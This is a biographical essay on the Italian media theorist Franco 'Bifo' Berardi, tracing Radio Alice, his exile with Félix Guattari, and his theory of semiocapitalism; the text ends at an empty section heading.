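# Franco "Bifo" Berardi: his life and work, from Radio Alice to the theory of semiocapitalism

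## Bologna, the workerist left and Radio Alice (1949–1977)

Franco Berardi, known as Bifo, is an Italian activist, media theorist and essayist, born in Bologna in 1949. Readers abroad know him mainly for his books about how digital work and finance affect attention, language and mental health. In Italy he is also known for Radio Alice, a small station he helped found in Bologna in 1976, which the police shut down thirteen months later.

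Berardi grew up in Bologna, where voters had kept the Italian Communist Party (PCI) in power since the war. *Il lungo carnevale del Movimento del '77 a Bologna* (Russo 2021), a doctoral thesis on the city's counterculture, describes Bologna as the party's shop window. Young radicals who opposed the city government were therefore opposing communists. The conflict worsened after 1973, when the party's secretary, Enrico Berlinguer, proposed a "historic compromise", an understanding with the Christian Democrats, who had led every national government since the end of 1945. By the summer of 1976, a Christian Democrat cabinet under Giulio Andreotti stayed in office because the PCI chose not to vote it down. The PCI also backed emergency laws that widened police powers. According to a thesis chapter in the online archive of Radio Onda Rossa, a free radio station in Rome, the PCI newspaper *l'Unità*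 used "autonomi", the name for the radicals to the party's left, as a synonym for thugs and vandals.

### The refusal of work

Berardi's politics came from operaismo, or "workerism", a current that took shape in the early 1960s around the journals *Quaderni Rossi* and *Classe Operaia*. In 1964 the philosopher Mario Tronti argued that workers' struggles come first and that capital develops its plans and machines in response. Most Marxists of the time told the history of industry from capital's side, with workers reacting to investment and new technology.

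The refusal of work follows from that reversal. Car plants in the north had filled up with migrants from the south, who had no craft to be proud of and no wish to spend a lifetime on the line. They stayed at home, slowed down, or struck without asking the union. Each of these acts makes labour more expensive and less reliable, which gives the employer a reason to buy a machine that produces the same goods in fewer hours. If the machine halves the hours, the owner can dismiss half the workforce, or everybody can work half the day for the same pay. The outcome depends on whether the owner or the workers are stronger. Workerists saw absenteeism and slowdowns as a force that drove technology forward and trained people to claim the time it saved. The PCI, by contrast, honoured the good worker and wanted to run the factories better.

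The workerists took the second half of the argument from a few pages of Marx's notebooks of 1857–58, known as the "Fragment on Machines", which *Quaderni Rossi* published in Italian translation in 1964. Marx argued that as industry mechanises, output depends less on hours worked and more on science and technique, the knowledge of a whole society built into its equipment. He called this knowledge the "general intellect". In his account, capitalism still measures wealth in hours of labour, because employers pay by the hour and profit from hours they do not pay for, yet it keeps reducing the labour it needs. Marx expected this measure to break down eventually, and thought the hours set free could become time for people's own development. Workerists read this as a promise that automation could free people from labour, provided that they took control of it.

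The argument is weakest in assuming that the employer will respond by automating. He can also move the plant, hire cheaper workers or break the union, and if he does automate he will try to keep the savings. Raniero Panzieri, who founded *Quaderni Rossi*, had warned in its first issue in 1961 that machinery designed by capitalists has their discipline built into it, so that changing the owner would not be enough. Sceptics could later point to Fiat, where the free time came as layoffs. The company brought robots into its body shops in the late 1970s and suspended about 23,000 workers in the autumn of 1980. A workerist can answer that the workers lost that struggle, and that nobody had guaranteed they would win. That seems fair to me as a reading of Tronti, but it leaves the promise in the Fragment much more conditional than the slogans were.

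### From the youth federation to *A/traverso*

According to the usual biographical notes, Berardi joined the PCI's youth federation in 1962, at twelve or thirteen, and was later expelled for "factionalism", the party's term for organising dissent from within. He took part in the 1968 protests at the University of Bologna, where he graduated in aesthetics. In those years he met the workerist philosopher Antonio Negri and joined Potere Operaio ("Workers' Power"), a revolutionary group outside parliament that took workerist ideas to the factory gates. He published *Contro il lavoro* ("Against Work") in 1970. After Potere Operaio broke up in 1973, Berardi, who later criticised the group, moved into Autonomia, the loose movement that followed it. Autonomia had no central committee, and students, casual workers and the unemployed were as important in it as factory workers.

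Berardi's own addition concerned writers. He wrote *Scrittura e movimento* ("Writing and Movement") in April and May 1972 and published it in 1974. Russo finds the prose heavy and repetitive, with some reason, but the argument is not hard to follow. Berardi argued that the capitalism of the 1960s had drawn intellectual work into the production of value, through advertising and mass communication among other things. The writer had become a kind of worker, so he could no longer pose as an observer or leader of the working class. In Berardi's view, realist novelists had missed this and put strikers into their books without changing how they wrote. The avant-gardes did attack the language, but they imagined that art stood outside the system and could serve as a weapon against it. Berardi concluded that writing is "neither mirror nor machine" but a practice, one activity among others inside a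 struggle, where it may or may not change things.

The journal *A/traverso*, published from 1975, was the attempt to write like that. *Attraverso* means "across" or "through", and the slash exposes *traverso*, "sideways". The group played with words like this all the time. In "Inform/AZIONE", the capitals pick out *azione*, "action", within the word for information, which roughly sums up the group's theory. An article of January 1975 opens with the statement that informing is not enough, and asks who sends and who receives, with *chi* ("who") spelt *Ki*. It calls for "another information about other facts" rather than a more accurate version of the official news, and for a "guerrilla war of information" in which technically trained workers would break up the flow of messages from above. *Sulla strada di Alice. Bologna, 1977* (De Angelis, 2020) lists among the keywords of this milieu "Mao-dadaism",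 a half-joking name for revolutionary politics crossed with the nonsense and collage of Dada.

### How the station worked

In November 1974 the collective paid a little over 300,000 lire for a transmitter from an American tank of the Second World War. They put it under the roof of a building at 41 via del Pratello, a street with an old reputation for thieves and prostitutes. The law was unclear. Constitutional Court rulings of 1974 had weakened the state's broadcasting monopoly, and small stations began broadcasting while politicians argued over new rules. The court did not expressly open the local airwaves until July 1976.

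Accounts of Radio Alice's starting date differ because the station started twice. A catalogue by the bookseller L'Arengario (2015) dates its birth to 2 January 1976 and quotes a broadcast of 26 January. Russo also describes a first transmission that month, to the sound of Jefferson Airplane's "White Rabbit", and says daily broadcasting began on 9 February. The signal reached about fifteen kilometres, and the audience averaged about 30,000.

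Radio Alice was, as Russo writes, "one of the first" free radio stations in Italy. Author notes on Berardi sometimes call it the first, but Radio Milano International had gone on the air in March 1975. *RADIOACTIVITY #1 Radio Alice*, a podcast from the Barcelona museum MACBA, also presents it as not the country's only such experiment. Russo names sixteen founders and presenters, including Maurizio Torrealta and the comics artist Filippo Scòzzari, so the station was not simply Berardi's.

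Radio Alice's real novelty was its use of the telephone. Other stations took calls, but they screened them and kept them short. Alice put every caller straight on the air for as long as the caller liked, and allowed swearing, blasphemy and dialect. It had no schedule for the calls to interrupt. Women on a two-hour strike rang to ask for music or for a chance to talk about the 35-hour week. An anonymous caller threatened the "dirty communists" over their radio station, and an anti-fascist committee at a local hospital offered help day or night. One caller said nothing and played the saxophone for a couple of minutes. The presenters said they were sure it was Vladimir Mayakovsky, the Soviet poet who had died in 1930 and was a sort of patron saint of the group.

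Radio Alice took its name from Lewis Carroll. According to the introduction to Connexions' *Radio Alice*, an English transcript of one broadcast, the founders wanted to upset the ordinary way of talking as the Alice books do. When newspapers complained of dirty language, the collective replied by splitting another word, turning *osceno* (obscene) into "off the scene". Alice was obscene, it said, because it spoke about what respectable people keep offstage, such as the body, desire, and the wish to stay in bed in the morning. The station's style of broadcasting thus continued the refusal of work.

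The open line rested on the theory that speech can act on events. In a news bulletin, a reporter tells listeners about something that has happened elsewhere. But if someone rings from a street corner and listeners go there, the call becomes part of what happens on that corner. After three months the founders admitted, in a text that Russo quotes, that the movement had entered the radio "with all its wealth, but also with all its misery". At night the microphone went from hand to hand, and the founders called some of those who held it zombies. They feared that bores would turn the station into a pulpit, or that endless music would cover their own silence. But they had spent years attacking leaders and did not want to take charge. Their solution was to become "minor", an idea from the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, though it was rather vague as a way of running a radio station.

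### The arrest of 1976

In the same year the authorities held Berardi in San Giovanni in Monte, then a prison in central Bologna. According to Russo, they accused him first of belonging to the Red Brigades, a clandestine armed group, and later of ordering attacks in the city. Neither accusation concerned what he had said on the air.

Berardi treated the case as a question of language. In a communiqué that the collective printed in *Alice è il diavolo* ("Alice Is the Devil", 1976), he called it a frame-up and analysed the word "conspire". *Cospirare*, he wrote, "means breathing together", and the state wanted to take the group's breath away because its members refused to breathe alone, each in his own workplace and family. He confessed to a single attack, on the separation of life from desire. The text illustrates the method of *A/traverso* very well, taking a word from the prosecutor's vocabulary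 and using its root meaning to make a counter-charge. It is a thin defence, offering little beyond a denial that Berardi had ordered an attack.

### 11–13 March 1977

By early 1977 students had occupied universities in several cities, and the press was writing about a "movement of '77". On the morning of Friday 11 March the Catholic group Comunione e Liberazione held an assembly at the University of Bologna's anatomy institute. A few medical students from the movement tried to get in, and stewards threw them out. Belpoliti writes in *Storia di un anno* that the students burst in and broke up the meeting, but the historian Franca Menneas, whom Russo follows, points out that there were only four or five of them against about four hundred. More students arrived, the Catholics barricaded themselves in, and police and carabinieri (Italy's militarised police force) came and charged.

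The clashes moved to nearby streets, where someone threw a petrol bomb at a carabinieri vehicle. Massimo Tramontani, a young carabiniere, then fired several shots at a group of demonstrators in via Mascarella and killed Francesco Lorusso. Lorusso was a student and a militant of the far-left group Lotta Continua, or a former militant according to Belpoliti. Staff of the Zanichelli publishing house saw a uniformed man rest his arm on a car and take aim. The investigating magistrate, Bruno Catalanotti, later said that there had been no need to use firearms.

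Radio Alice announced the death at about half past one. That afternoon some 8,000 people marched on the Christian Democrats' headquarters. Demonstrators smashed shop windows, burned a Catholic bookshop, occupied railway tracks and tried to set fire to two police stations. One participant told Radio Alice that everybody had chosen a violent demonstration and prepared the bottles, and that it was not the work of infiltrators.

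On Saturday 12 March the communist mayor, Renato Zangheri, complained that nobody had informed the city government until 2 p.m. the day before, and reminded the police that Italy had no death penalty. About 350 of the movement's most experienced militants had left for a national demonstration in Rome. At 5 p.m. police attacked the university quarter from three sides, and control of piazza Verdi, its main square, changed hands during the evening. At around 10.30 p.m., people raided a gun shop, the only action that the movement disowns in its own chronicle. At 11.15 p.m. the police closed Radio Alice.

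By sunrise on Sunday 13 March, nearly 3,000 police and carabinieri had occupied the quarter. Russo cites a count of three armoured cars and three American M113 troop carriers, though tanks are popularly remembered in via Zamboni. By now the PCI was calling for police action against "armed groups of provocateurs". Friends of the station tried to broadcast again as the "12 March Collective", but a whistle on the frequency drowned them out.

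Reference works disagree on who carried out the raid. Some name the carabinieri, but the better evidence points to the police. The presenter on the air that night says "police" throughout, and the Italian transcript in Russo's thesis labels the intruder's voice *Polizia*, although Russo himself writes only of "forces of order". *Radio Alice, non violenza, orti metropolitani* (De Michele, 2023) describes police in riot gear. Belpoliti also names the police, as does an article in the online newspaper Il Post for the station's fiftieth anniversary, which adds that they wrecked the premises. The confusion may have arisen because a carabiniere had shot Lorusso the day before.

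### Did Radio Alice direct the riots?

Prosecutors charged several of the station's leading figures with inciting riot. The recording of 12 March is the best evidence for judging the charge and the clearest example of how Radio Alice used the telephone.

Early in the transcript that Connexions reproduces, a breathless caller reports that police are charging from two streets. The presenter asks where the comrades are. The caller says they are in piazza Verdi and asks for more people, because there are few of them. Somebody else asks anyone who can see the police near Porta Zamboni to ring at once, since people there have to put up new barricades. Another caller lists the closed streets and suggests a way round. Within a short time, one voice announces a complete defeat and another reports sunshine and a wind blowing the tear gas back at the police.

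A prosecutor could use these broadcasts as evidence. The presenters knew that people in a street fight were using the radio to find out where to go. Later, with police at the door, the presenter himself told all comrades to be in piazza Maggiore before midnight.

Much of the same tape does not sound like a command post. The presenters had no plan to give out and often did not know what was happening. They denied a rumour that the police had sacked a restaurant, and asked for someone to ring with more precise news. A man who said he spoke for a group of workers threatened to come and break their bones, and they argued with him on the air. A woman wept as she told them that workers' pickets had kept students out of the main square. When the police began to beat on the door, Valerio Minnella, who is heard here, asked them for a search warrant and told them to lower their guns, called the lawyers,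 and put on a record, which turned out to be Beethoven. He said the helmets reminded him of the film *The Lost Honour of Katharina Blum*. He told listeners that four of them were in the studio, doing their job of "counter-information".

The station's answer was strange, because the *A/traverso* group had always maintained that counter-information was not enough. Correcting the official version still left one side talking and the other listening. The group wanted speech that intervenes, and the station's broadcasts on 12 March did intervene. The tape does not show that the station directed events, since most of the instructions came from callers and many contradicted one another, but the station did more than inform.

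A protest dated 18 March, signed by Berardi and Jean-Paul Sartre, among others, made a better argument for the station, one that did not depend on what Alice had broadcast. It compared the closure to permanently seizing a newspaper and arresting its whole staff, including the printers. If somebody had committed a crime on the air, the law already provided for charging that person. By the summer Berardi was in Paris.

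## Paris with Guattari, then street television and teaching in Milan (1977–2008)

Several years before he met Félix Guattari, Berardi used one of Guattari's books to get out of the army. Guattari (1930–1992) was a French psychoanalyst and far-left militant who worked at La Borde, a psychiatric clinic in the Loire valley, and wrote *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. In The White Review's *Interview with Franco ‘Bifo’ Berardi*, Berardi says he was fed up after two months as a conscript, and had read that a French psychoanalyst recommended craziness as a tool against exploitation. So one night he refused to leave his guard post, announcing that he would defend the homeland for as long as his energy lasted. In the morning the army sent him to hospital, where he spent ten days.

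The story rests on Berardi's word, and the details vary. Guattari's biographer François Dosse, in *Félix Guattari & The “Molecular Revolution”*, says he was twenty-three at the time, which would mean 1972 or 1973. Goddard, in *Felix and Alice in Wonderland*, follows Berardi's memoir of Guattari, gives the year as 1974 and says he acted out a schizophrenic episode before a medical colonel. The accounts name the book differently because its French title is *Psychoanalysis and Transversality* and its Italian title is *A Tomb for Oedipus*. A friend got *Anti-Oedipus* to him in prison in 1976. Goddard writes that Berardi started *A/traverso* after his release, which cannot be right, since the journal had been appearing since 1975.

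### Arrest in Paris

On 14 March 1977, two days after the police closed Radio Alice, an international warrant was issued for Berardi's arrest. *Un “printemps romain?”* (Morini 2014), a study of French press coverage of the Italian movement, gives the charges as incitement to crime and membership of a subversive association. Berardi left Italy by way of Milan and reached Paris on 30 May. A few days later Gianmarco Montesano, a painter he knew from Potere Operaio, introduced him to Guattari. Until that year Guattari had known little about Italian politics apart from the movement against psychiatric hospitals. But shortly before meeting Berardi, he had praised the station in his preface to the French edition of *Alice è il diavolo*, which Montesano had helped to translate.

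Police arrested Berardi in Paris on 7 July. Dosse writes that Italian police were waiting at a friend's door. Morini writes that French police arrested him on behalf of Catalanotti, the Bologna magistrate, which is more likely because Italian officers had no powers in Paris. Morini takes the date from Dosse, but it fits with the newspaper *Libération* reporting the arrest in its issue of 9–10 July. Berardi was held in the Santé prison and then in Fresnes. Guattari and his friends set up a defence committee, the Centre d'initiatives pour de nouveaux espaces de liberté (CINEL, "Centre of Initiatives for New Spaces of Freedom"), with an office in rue de Vaugirard and its own journal.

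Dosse writes that Italy's extradition request accused Berardi of leading a gang behind a kidnapping in Bologna, and that his French lawyers, including Georges Kiejman, easily showed that this was absurd. In Dosse's account, the court refused extradition on 11 July and France took him in as a refugee. This compresses the sequence, since Morini describes the 11 July decision as provisional release. On 27 July the Trotskyist daily *Rouge* still called his situation provisional and dependent on the Italian request, in an interview reprinted in Archives Getaway's *Liasse 3* (2013). *Guattari on Air* (Lefebvre, 2021), a history of Guattari's part in French free radio, says that Berardi was recognized as a refugee soon afterwards. The final refusal must therefore have come after late July, though its exact date is uncertain.

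Berardi moved into Guattari's flat in rue de Condé. On 12 July, the day after his release, he and two other presenters from Radio Alice spoke anonymously on Radio Verte, an illegal ecologist station broadcasting from a small room at the newspaper *Le Matin de Paris*.

### The appeal and the congress

Berardi told Dosse that he and Guattari wrote the French intellectuals' appeal against repression in Italy on the afternoon he left prison. But Morini found it in *Le Monde* of 29 June, eight days before Berardi's arrest, with twenty-seven signatures, including those of Sartre, Deleuze and Michel Foucault. An English version, *Appeal by J.P. Sartre and Other French Intellectuals* (posted online in 2009), is dated 8 July and has an introduction linking it to the arrest. The appeal's wording supports the earlier date. It lists arrested lawyers, a publisher, academics under investigation in Padua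 and twelve people from Radio Alice, but never mentions Berardi, which would be odd if his arrest had prompted it. He had known Guattari since early June, so he may still have helped draft it. The Italian magazine Doppiozero partly credits Maria-Antonietta Macciocchi, a former communist politician living in Paris.

The signatories addressed the appeal to an upcoming conference of Eastern and Western governments in Belgrade. They accused the PCI and the Christian Democrats of running what amounted to a one-party system and dividing up the state, with the banks and the army going to one party and the police to the other. They said three hundred militants were in jail. The PCI's historian Paolo Spriano replied that Italy was the freest country in the capitalist West, and communist papers hinted that Sartre was unwell. Even *il manifesto*, the paper of a group that had broken with the PCI, said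 the French were exaggerating.

The charge that Italy was a one-party state was wrong. The Christian Democrats and the PCI had won 38 and 34 per cent of the vote in a free election, and the PCI did not hold a single ministry. The list of arrests and police searches was harder to dismiss. Morini observes that French papers changed their vocabulary that year. In the spring they had described a revolt of people shut out of secure jobs. From July they wrote about "dissidents" whom the state was persecuting for their opinions, and they stopped mentioning the armed wing of Autonomia. Comparisons with the Soviet bloc were circulating. *Rouge* opened its interview with Berardi with its reporter's admission that he had misread a headline about the release of all political prisoners in Poland, taking *Pologne* for *Bologne* (Bologna).

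Mayor Zangheri had invited the French to come and see for themselves, and many did. The congress against repression took place on 23–25 September 1977 (Dosse puts it a day earlier). Dosse puts attendance at eighty thousand, while *Le Nouvel Observateur* put it at forty thousand in a headline. Berardi could not safely return, so he followed the congress by telephone from Paris. Guattari went, and crowds rushed up to touch and kiss him, which one companion compared to Jesus walking on water.

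The communist city fed and housed its critics, and there were no riots. The French communist daily *l'Humanité* described this as a lesson in democracy, and it did make talk of a city under siege look dated. In the sports arena, the argument turned from repression to guns and whether the movement should break with those who carried them, but it was never settled. Russo notes that historians tend to treat the congress as the end of the movement. Berardi later said that everybody had been waiting for a "magic word" that never came. He came to think that repression was the wrong theme because it let the state set the terms, and that the movement should have met to affirm what it could create. He conceded that a better theme would not have changed history, and it seems unlikely that one would have ended the argument about guns.

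### What Berardi took from Guattari

Classical psychoanalysis traces a patient's wishes to the family, above all to what the child wanted from its mother and father. Deleuze and Guattari thought this far too narrow. In *Anti-Oedipus* they argued that desire is an activity rather than a longing for something missing. It attaches people to jobs, machines, crowds and flags, and every society has to organise those attachments to last. They based their alternative, schizoanalysis, on this idea. If a clerk could not get out of bed, a classical analyst would ask about her father. A schizoanalyst would also ask what goes on in the office, who else there feels the same, and which groups or routines she might join or leave, and would then try changing one of these to see what happens. The name refers to schizophrenic delirium, which ranges beyond the family to history, machines and gods. Deleuze and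 Guattari were not recommending the illness, though a conscript reading quickly could think they were.

Berardi says that Guattari taught him to see "social processes as productions of the unconscious". In practice this meant treating moods as political facts. He also took from Guattari the idea that change spreads by contagion, as new habits pass from person to person without a central committee directing them. When journalists call the stock market euphoric or depressed, Berardi even treats this as a diagnosis, not just a metaphor. This is partly plausible, since traders do panic together. But a share index has no nervous system, and Berardi gives no test for telling a diagnosis from a figure of speech.

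Berardi also shared Guattari's belief in small media. Late in life, Guattari wrote of a coming "post-media" era but never defined it closely, and Goddard works out what he meant from his texts on Radio Alice. Guattari thought mass media shape what millions of people want and accustom them to having others speak for them. A post-media era would begin when groups used media equipment to change themselves. Better machines alone would not bring it about, and Guattari asked why computing had so far only reinforced the old mass culture.

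Guattari used Radio Alice as his example because listeners could phone in. A woman who had never spoken in public could ring the station, hear a stranger answer her on the air, and then go down to the square, where some of the other listeners were standing about. Her opinion mattered less to Guattari than her having become somebody who speaks. He contrasted this with community radio, which gives a group airtime to put its case, and with party radio, which he thought of as a megaphone for mobilising the masses.

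In July 1977 Berardi described a much more orderly station to *Rouge*. He spoke of listening groups in technical schools, prisons, suburban cafés and two factories. The schedule he described had morning programmes for people working at home, a midday bulletin, and a slot on factory work from six to eight. The editors met on Sunday evenings to choose the week's main theme. According to other accounts, Alice had no schedule, and Berardi may have made the station sound more organised for an interviewer who kept asking who gave the orders. Still, he said plainly that he did not believe in "mad" democracy and that the editors had a directing role, which Guattari's theory leaves out.

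Attempts to apply the theory in France went badly. According to Lefebvre, Guattari idealised Radio Alice and tried in vain to import it. In September 1977 he and Antoine Lefébure, who ran Radio Verte, founded an association to free the airwaves. Within weeks they fell out over Klaus Croissant, a West German lawyer who had defended the Red Army Faction leader Andreas Baader and was now fighting extradition from France. Lefébure would not lend his transmitter to a cause so close to terrorism. Guattari's circle got another from Andrea Zanobetti, Radio Alice's technician, and on 24 October went on the air from Simone de Beauvoir's bathroom. Their broadcasts were usually short, tied to a single campaign, and made from borrowed rooms, so hardly anyone could have got into the habit of phoning in. The station most like Alice was Radio 93, based in a bookshop in Saint-Denis. It gave out its telephone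 number and put listeners on the air. It began daily broadcasts on 24 April 1978, and police seized its equipment four days later.

### Magazines, cyberpunk and second thoughts

According to his author notes, Berardi wrote during the 1980s for *Semiotext(e)* in New York, *Chimères* (the journal Deleuze and Guattari founded in Paris) and *Metropoli* (a Rome magazine close to Autonomia). *Semiotext(e)*'s 1980 issue on Autonomia included an essay by him, so he had some American readers long before his books came out in English. It is unclear when he moved back to Italy. According to Doppiozero, an Italian publisher brought out *Dell'innocenza* ("On Innocence"), his interpretation of 1977, in 1987, but he could have published it from abroad.

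In the first half of the 1990s, when few Italians had an internet connection, he wrote *Mutazione e cyberpunk* and *Cibernauti*, about the science fiction of hackers, implants and corporate networks. According to The White Review, he also helped found the online magazine rekombinant.org that decade.

*La nefasta utopia di Potere Operaio* ("The Baleful Utopia of Workers' Power", 1997) dealt with Berardi's own past. Despite the book's harsh title, he never abandoned the group's ideas about work. He objected to its Leninism, the belief that a disciplined organisation should lead the workers to insurrection. This disagreement went back at least to 1977, when he told *Rouge* that militants around *Rosso*, the main journal of organised Autonomia, had tried to take over the running of Radio Alice. The collective refused, and the militants walked out for several months.

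Berardi was gentler in his reckoning with Guattari. *Felix* (2001), the memoir he had promised to write when Guattari died, defends him against the British media theorist Richard Barbrook, who had called Deleuze and Guattari "holy fools" and argued that their love of networks and flows matched the ideology of Californian technology firms. Berardi admitted the resemblance, but answered that critics have to understand networks from the inside to subvert them, and that old-fashioned Leninists no longer could. His own serious complaint was that Guattari's philosophy is at its best while a group is coming together, and has little to offer when the group falls apart and its members are alone and depressed. A generation of militants had gone through this after 1977.

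By the time of the White Review interview, after his book *Heroes* (2015), he found Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation, "much more useful" for understanding the present, and felt guilty about it because Guattari had been his friend. Deleuze and Guattari, he said, had drawn a map of the future forty years earlier, and people were now living in it. He did not explain why he preferred Baudrillard, but it was probably because Baudrillard's predictions were closer to what he saw online. Guattari had hoped that more people speaking through more channels would set desire free, while Baudrillard expected images and messages to multiply until they referred mainly to one another.

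### Orfeo TV

Before that he tried the Radio Alice experiment again, this time on television. In June 2002 he and other veterans of the station started Orfeo TV in via Orfeo, Bologna. They made a transmitter from slightly modified receiver parts and broadcast for a few hours a day to homes within about 200 metres. Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's three biggest private channels and, as prime minister, had influence over the public broadcaster. The founders wanted to show that neighbours could make television themselves. Groups in other cities copied them, and the network, called Telestreet, grew to nearly a hundred stations.

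The stations looked for streets where hills or buildings blocked a national channel's signal, so that a tiny transmitter could use the channel's frequency without disturbing anybody. Italian law still required a licence, which the street stations did not have. They appealed to Article 21 of the constitution, which gives everyone the right to express their thoughts by any means. The argument was reasonable in principle but did not give them legal security. In 2003 the authorities closed Disco Volante, a street station in Senigallia, on the Adriatic coast, though they left most of the others alone.

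Telestreet had no hope of competing with Berlusconi. With a range of 200 metres, each station covered about an eighth of a square kilometre, so a hundred together would have covered less than a tenth of the municipality of Bologna. Telestreet makes more sense as a test of Guattari's idea, since people who had only watched television were now making it for their own street. The network faded as online video spread, and by 2012 Italy had switched off the analogue signal that the transmitters relied on. Anyone with a phone could by then reach far more people than Orfeo TV had, though usually through a platform owned by a large company.

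### Teaching

Berardi taught the social history of communication at the Brera academy of fine arts in Milan. It is uncertain when he started, but the author note to one of his books in English mentioned the post in 2009. In 2011 he helped found SCEPSI, the European School of Social Imagination, in San Marino.

Berardi also drew evidence from his teaching. He told The White Review that working with young people had led him to see in them "a sort of inability" to form empathic relations, which he connected with growing up in front of screens. This is one teacher's impression, without measurements of an earlier generation for comparison, and older people have often found the young cold. Berardi acknowledged that a new sensibility he could not understand might be forming. He also noticed that when he brought up loneliness or sexual unhappiness with students, they suddenly saw that they had something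 political in common.

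## Books on work, language and psychic suffering (2001–2021)

Berardi wrote *La fabbrica dell'infelicità* ("The Factory of Unhappiness") in the spring of 2000. He recalled in the Spanish edition, *La fábrica de la infelicidad* (Berardi, 2002), that the internet boom was then showing its first signs of trouble. The book came out in Italian in 2001, and he spent the next twenty years extending its theory. He believed that the economy now depended mainly on signs (language, images, code and financial data) and that it was wearing out the people who produced them. He called this economy semiocapitalism.

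### An economy of signs

In *What does Cognitariat Mean?* (2005), Berardi argued that mental work now produced most value, while automatic machines took over manual tasks. A car plant earns its money by reshaping metal, but an advertising agency or a bank earns it by arranging words, pictures and figures. Employers therefore wanted qualities other than physical strength in their staff. A travel agency, for example, needs somebody who pays attention, chooses words well and sounds as though she cares about the customer's holiday.

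Berardi called the people who do such work the cognitariat, joining "cognitive" to "proletariat". Other writers already used the terms "virtual class" or, like the French philosopher Pierre Lévy, "collective intelligence". Berardi thought these terms left out the workers' bodies, with their tense nerves and tired eyes.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that work with signs dominates. In *Reality check*, Wright (2005) was answering Antonio Negri, Michael Hardt and Maurizio Lazzarato on "immaterial labour", but his objections apply to Berardi too. He quoted the economic journalist Doug Henwood, who pointed out that the United States had far more truck drivers than computer professionals, and that half of humanity lived in the rural Third World, mostly farming. Berardi could reply that his claim was about value, not the number of workers. But Wright also drew on the philosopher George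 Caffentzis, who argued that profits flow from labour-intensive industries to those that use more machinery. If so, a software company with few employees may be collecting value that sweatshop workers produced, and its high earnings do not show where that value came from.

Berardi gave no measure of how much value mental work produced. He wrote that the link between hours and value had become hard to determine for such work, so it is unclear how he knew that it produced most of the value. The theory is more convincing as an account of office and media workers in rich countries.

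### Working time in packets

In *Info Labour and Precariousness*, an essay circulating by June 2005, Berardi argues that networks also change how companies buy labour. An industrial firm that needed eight hours of work a day had to hire a person, who had rent to pay, could fall ill and might belong to a union. Online, capital "buys packets of time", and it doesn't matter who supplies them. Software combines the pieces of work, and companies call workers on their mobile phones when their piece is due.

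Suppose a freelance subtitler in Bologna works for an agency of this kind. Her phone rings at nine in the evening, and she has forty minutes to subtitle a stretch of film. Somebody in Lisbon is subtitling the stretch before it, and somebody in Manila the stretch after. If this is her fifth such job of the day, the agency pays her for three hours and twenty minutes. But she has kept her phone on since eight in the morning, because another subtitler will take any job she misses. By the time she finishes, she has been working or on call for nearly fourteen hours.

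The subtitler is legally free to switch off her phone. Berardi called this freedom a fiction because she still has to buy food and pay rent, and he described the whole system as slavery. That word is too strong, because slave-owners hold people by force. The subtitler's problem is that no one has to keep employing her.

Berardi saw insecurity as an old condition that unions and nearly full employment had held back for a few decades in the middle of the twentieth century, and he thought a return to the job for life would be a step backwards. For him, the new development was the separation of working hours from the person who worked them. In *The Sadness of Post-Workerism*, the anthropologist David Graeber (2008) accused theorists of immaterial labour of describing the past very simply and the present in all its complexity, then announcing that the world had changed completely around 1970.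 The criticism has some force here, since dockers queued at the gates for half a day's work and women sewed at home by the piece long before mobile phones existed. But the phone did let employers buy much smaller pieces of work from people much further away.

Berardi also used the packets to explain why revolts by precarious workers do not spread. Workers in a car plant spent every day side by side, so a stoppage on one line could reach the next, but the subtitlers never meet. There are exceptions, such as the food couriers in London and Turin who went on strike in 2016 against companies that summoned them by app. Their strikes count against his pessimism, but they support his point about physical closeness because couriers wait outside the same restaurants.

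### Why workers came to love their jobs

Advocates of the refusal of work had assumed that people wanted to get away from the factory. By the 1990s many employees seemed to want more work, and *The Soul at Work* (Berardi, 2009) tries to explain the change.

Berardi used "soul" to mean whatever makes a body lean towards other bodies: its tastes and attachments, and its ability to pay attention and to appeal to somebody. He did not mean something that survives the body. Jason Smith, in a preface that Artbrain republished as *Soul on Strike*, explains this leaning through the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who imagined atoms falling side by side through empty space until one swerves and knocks into others, and a world begins to form. Marx's general intellect covered a society's knowledge, and Berardi's "soul" adds feeling to it. When a call-centre worker has to sound warm for eight hours, her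 employer is using her soul in this sense.

The book begins with the 1960s arguments about alienation. Many Marxists of the time thought alienated workers had lost something essentially human and had to recover it. The workerists saw an advantage in alienation, because workers who feel nothing for the assembly line can walk away from it, and those who walk away together have the beginnings of a community. Berardi kept this view, so the new attachment to work looked to him like a defeat, because workers who identify with their jobs have lost the distance that once helped them resist.

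He attributed the change partly to employers' defeat of the unions and to government welfare cuts, which left people taking what work they could get. He also thought mental work felt more personal. A metalworker could learn a chemical worker's job in a few days, but an architect and a lawyer cannot do each other's jobs, even though both work at a keyboard. The industrial worker's shift had been "a sort of temporary death" that ended with the siren, while the architect puts her own ideas into the drawing. Life outside work had also become more expensive and lonelier, so people looked for enjoyment in their jobs. Berardi told Fuller (2001), in *Bifo / Berardi, interview on 'The Factory of Unhappiness'*, that friends could no longer spend an evening in the city with little or no money, as they once had.

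Smith also points out that the movement of 1977 had set desire and creativity against the factory, and that managers then learned to ask workers for both. This is uncomfortable for Berardi's own generation, since its rebels had helped to shape what employers came to demand.

The figures he used in 2005 are weaker. He credited the economist Juliet Schor's *The Overworked American* with showing that the average American worked 148 hours more in 1996 than in 1973. Schor's book came out in 1991, so the 1996 figure must come from another source. He also cited official statistics in which the share of people working more than 49 hours a week rose from 13 per cent in 1976 to almost 19 per cent in 1998. That is a real increase, but about four in five workers still worked 49 hours or less. Long hours also do not prove that people like their jobs, as his own point about the cost of living implies.

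The media theorist McKenzie Wark admired Berardi. In a survey that e-flux excerpted in *McKenzie Wark on Franco "Bifo" Berardi*, Wark wrote that if anybody had found "a genealogy, and an affect" for life in the early twenty-first century, Berardi had. Wark also suspected that Berardi had distinguished too sharply between factory work and the work that followed, and doubted that the distinction held across different kinds of job. For example, a warehouse picker who takes orders from a headset works inside the digital network all day but may not love the work.

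Berardi ends the book with a call for "therapy", by which he means small groups that live differently and spread by contagion, an idea he learned from Guattari. He says little about how such groups would support themselves financially.

### Panic, then depression

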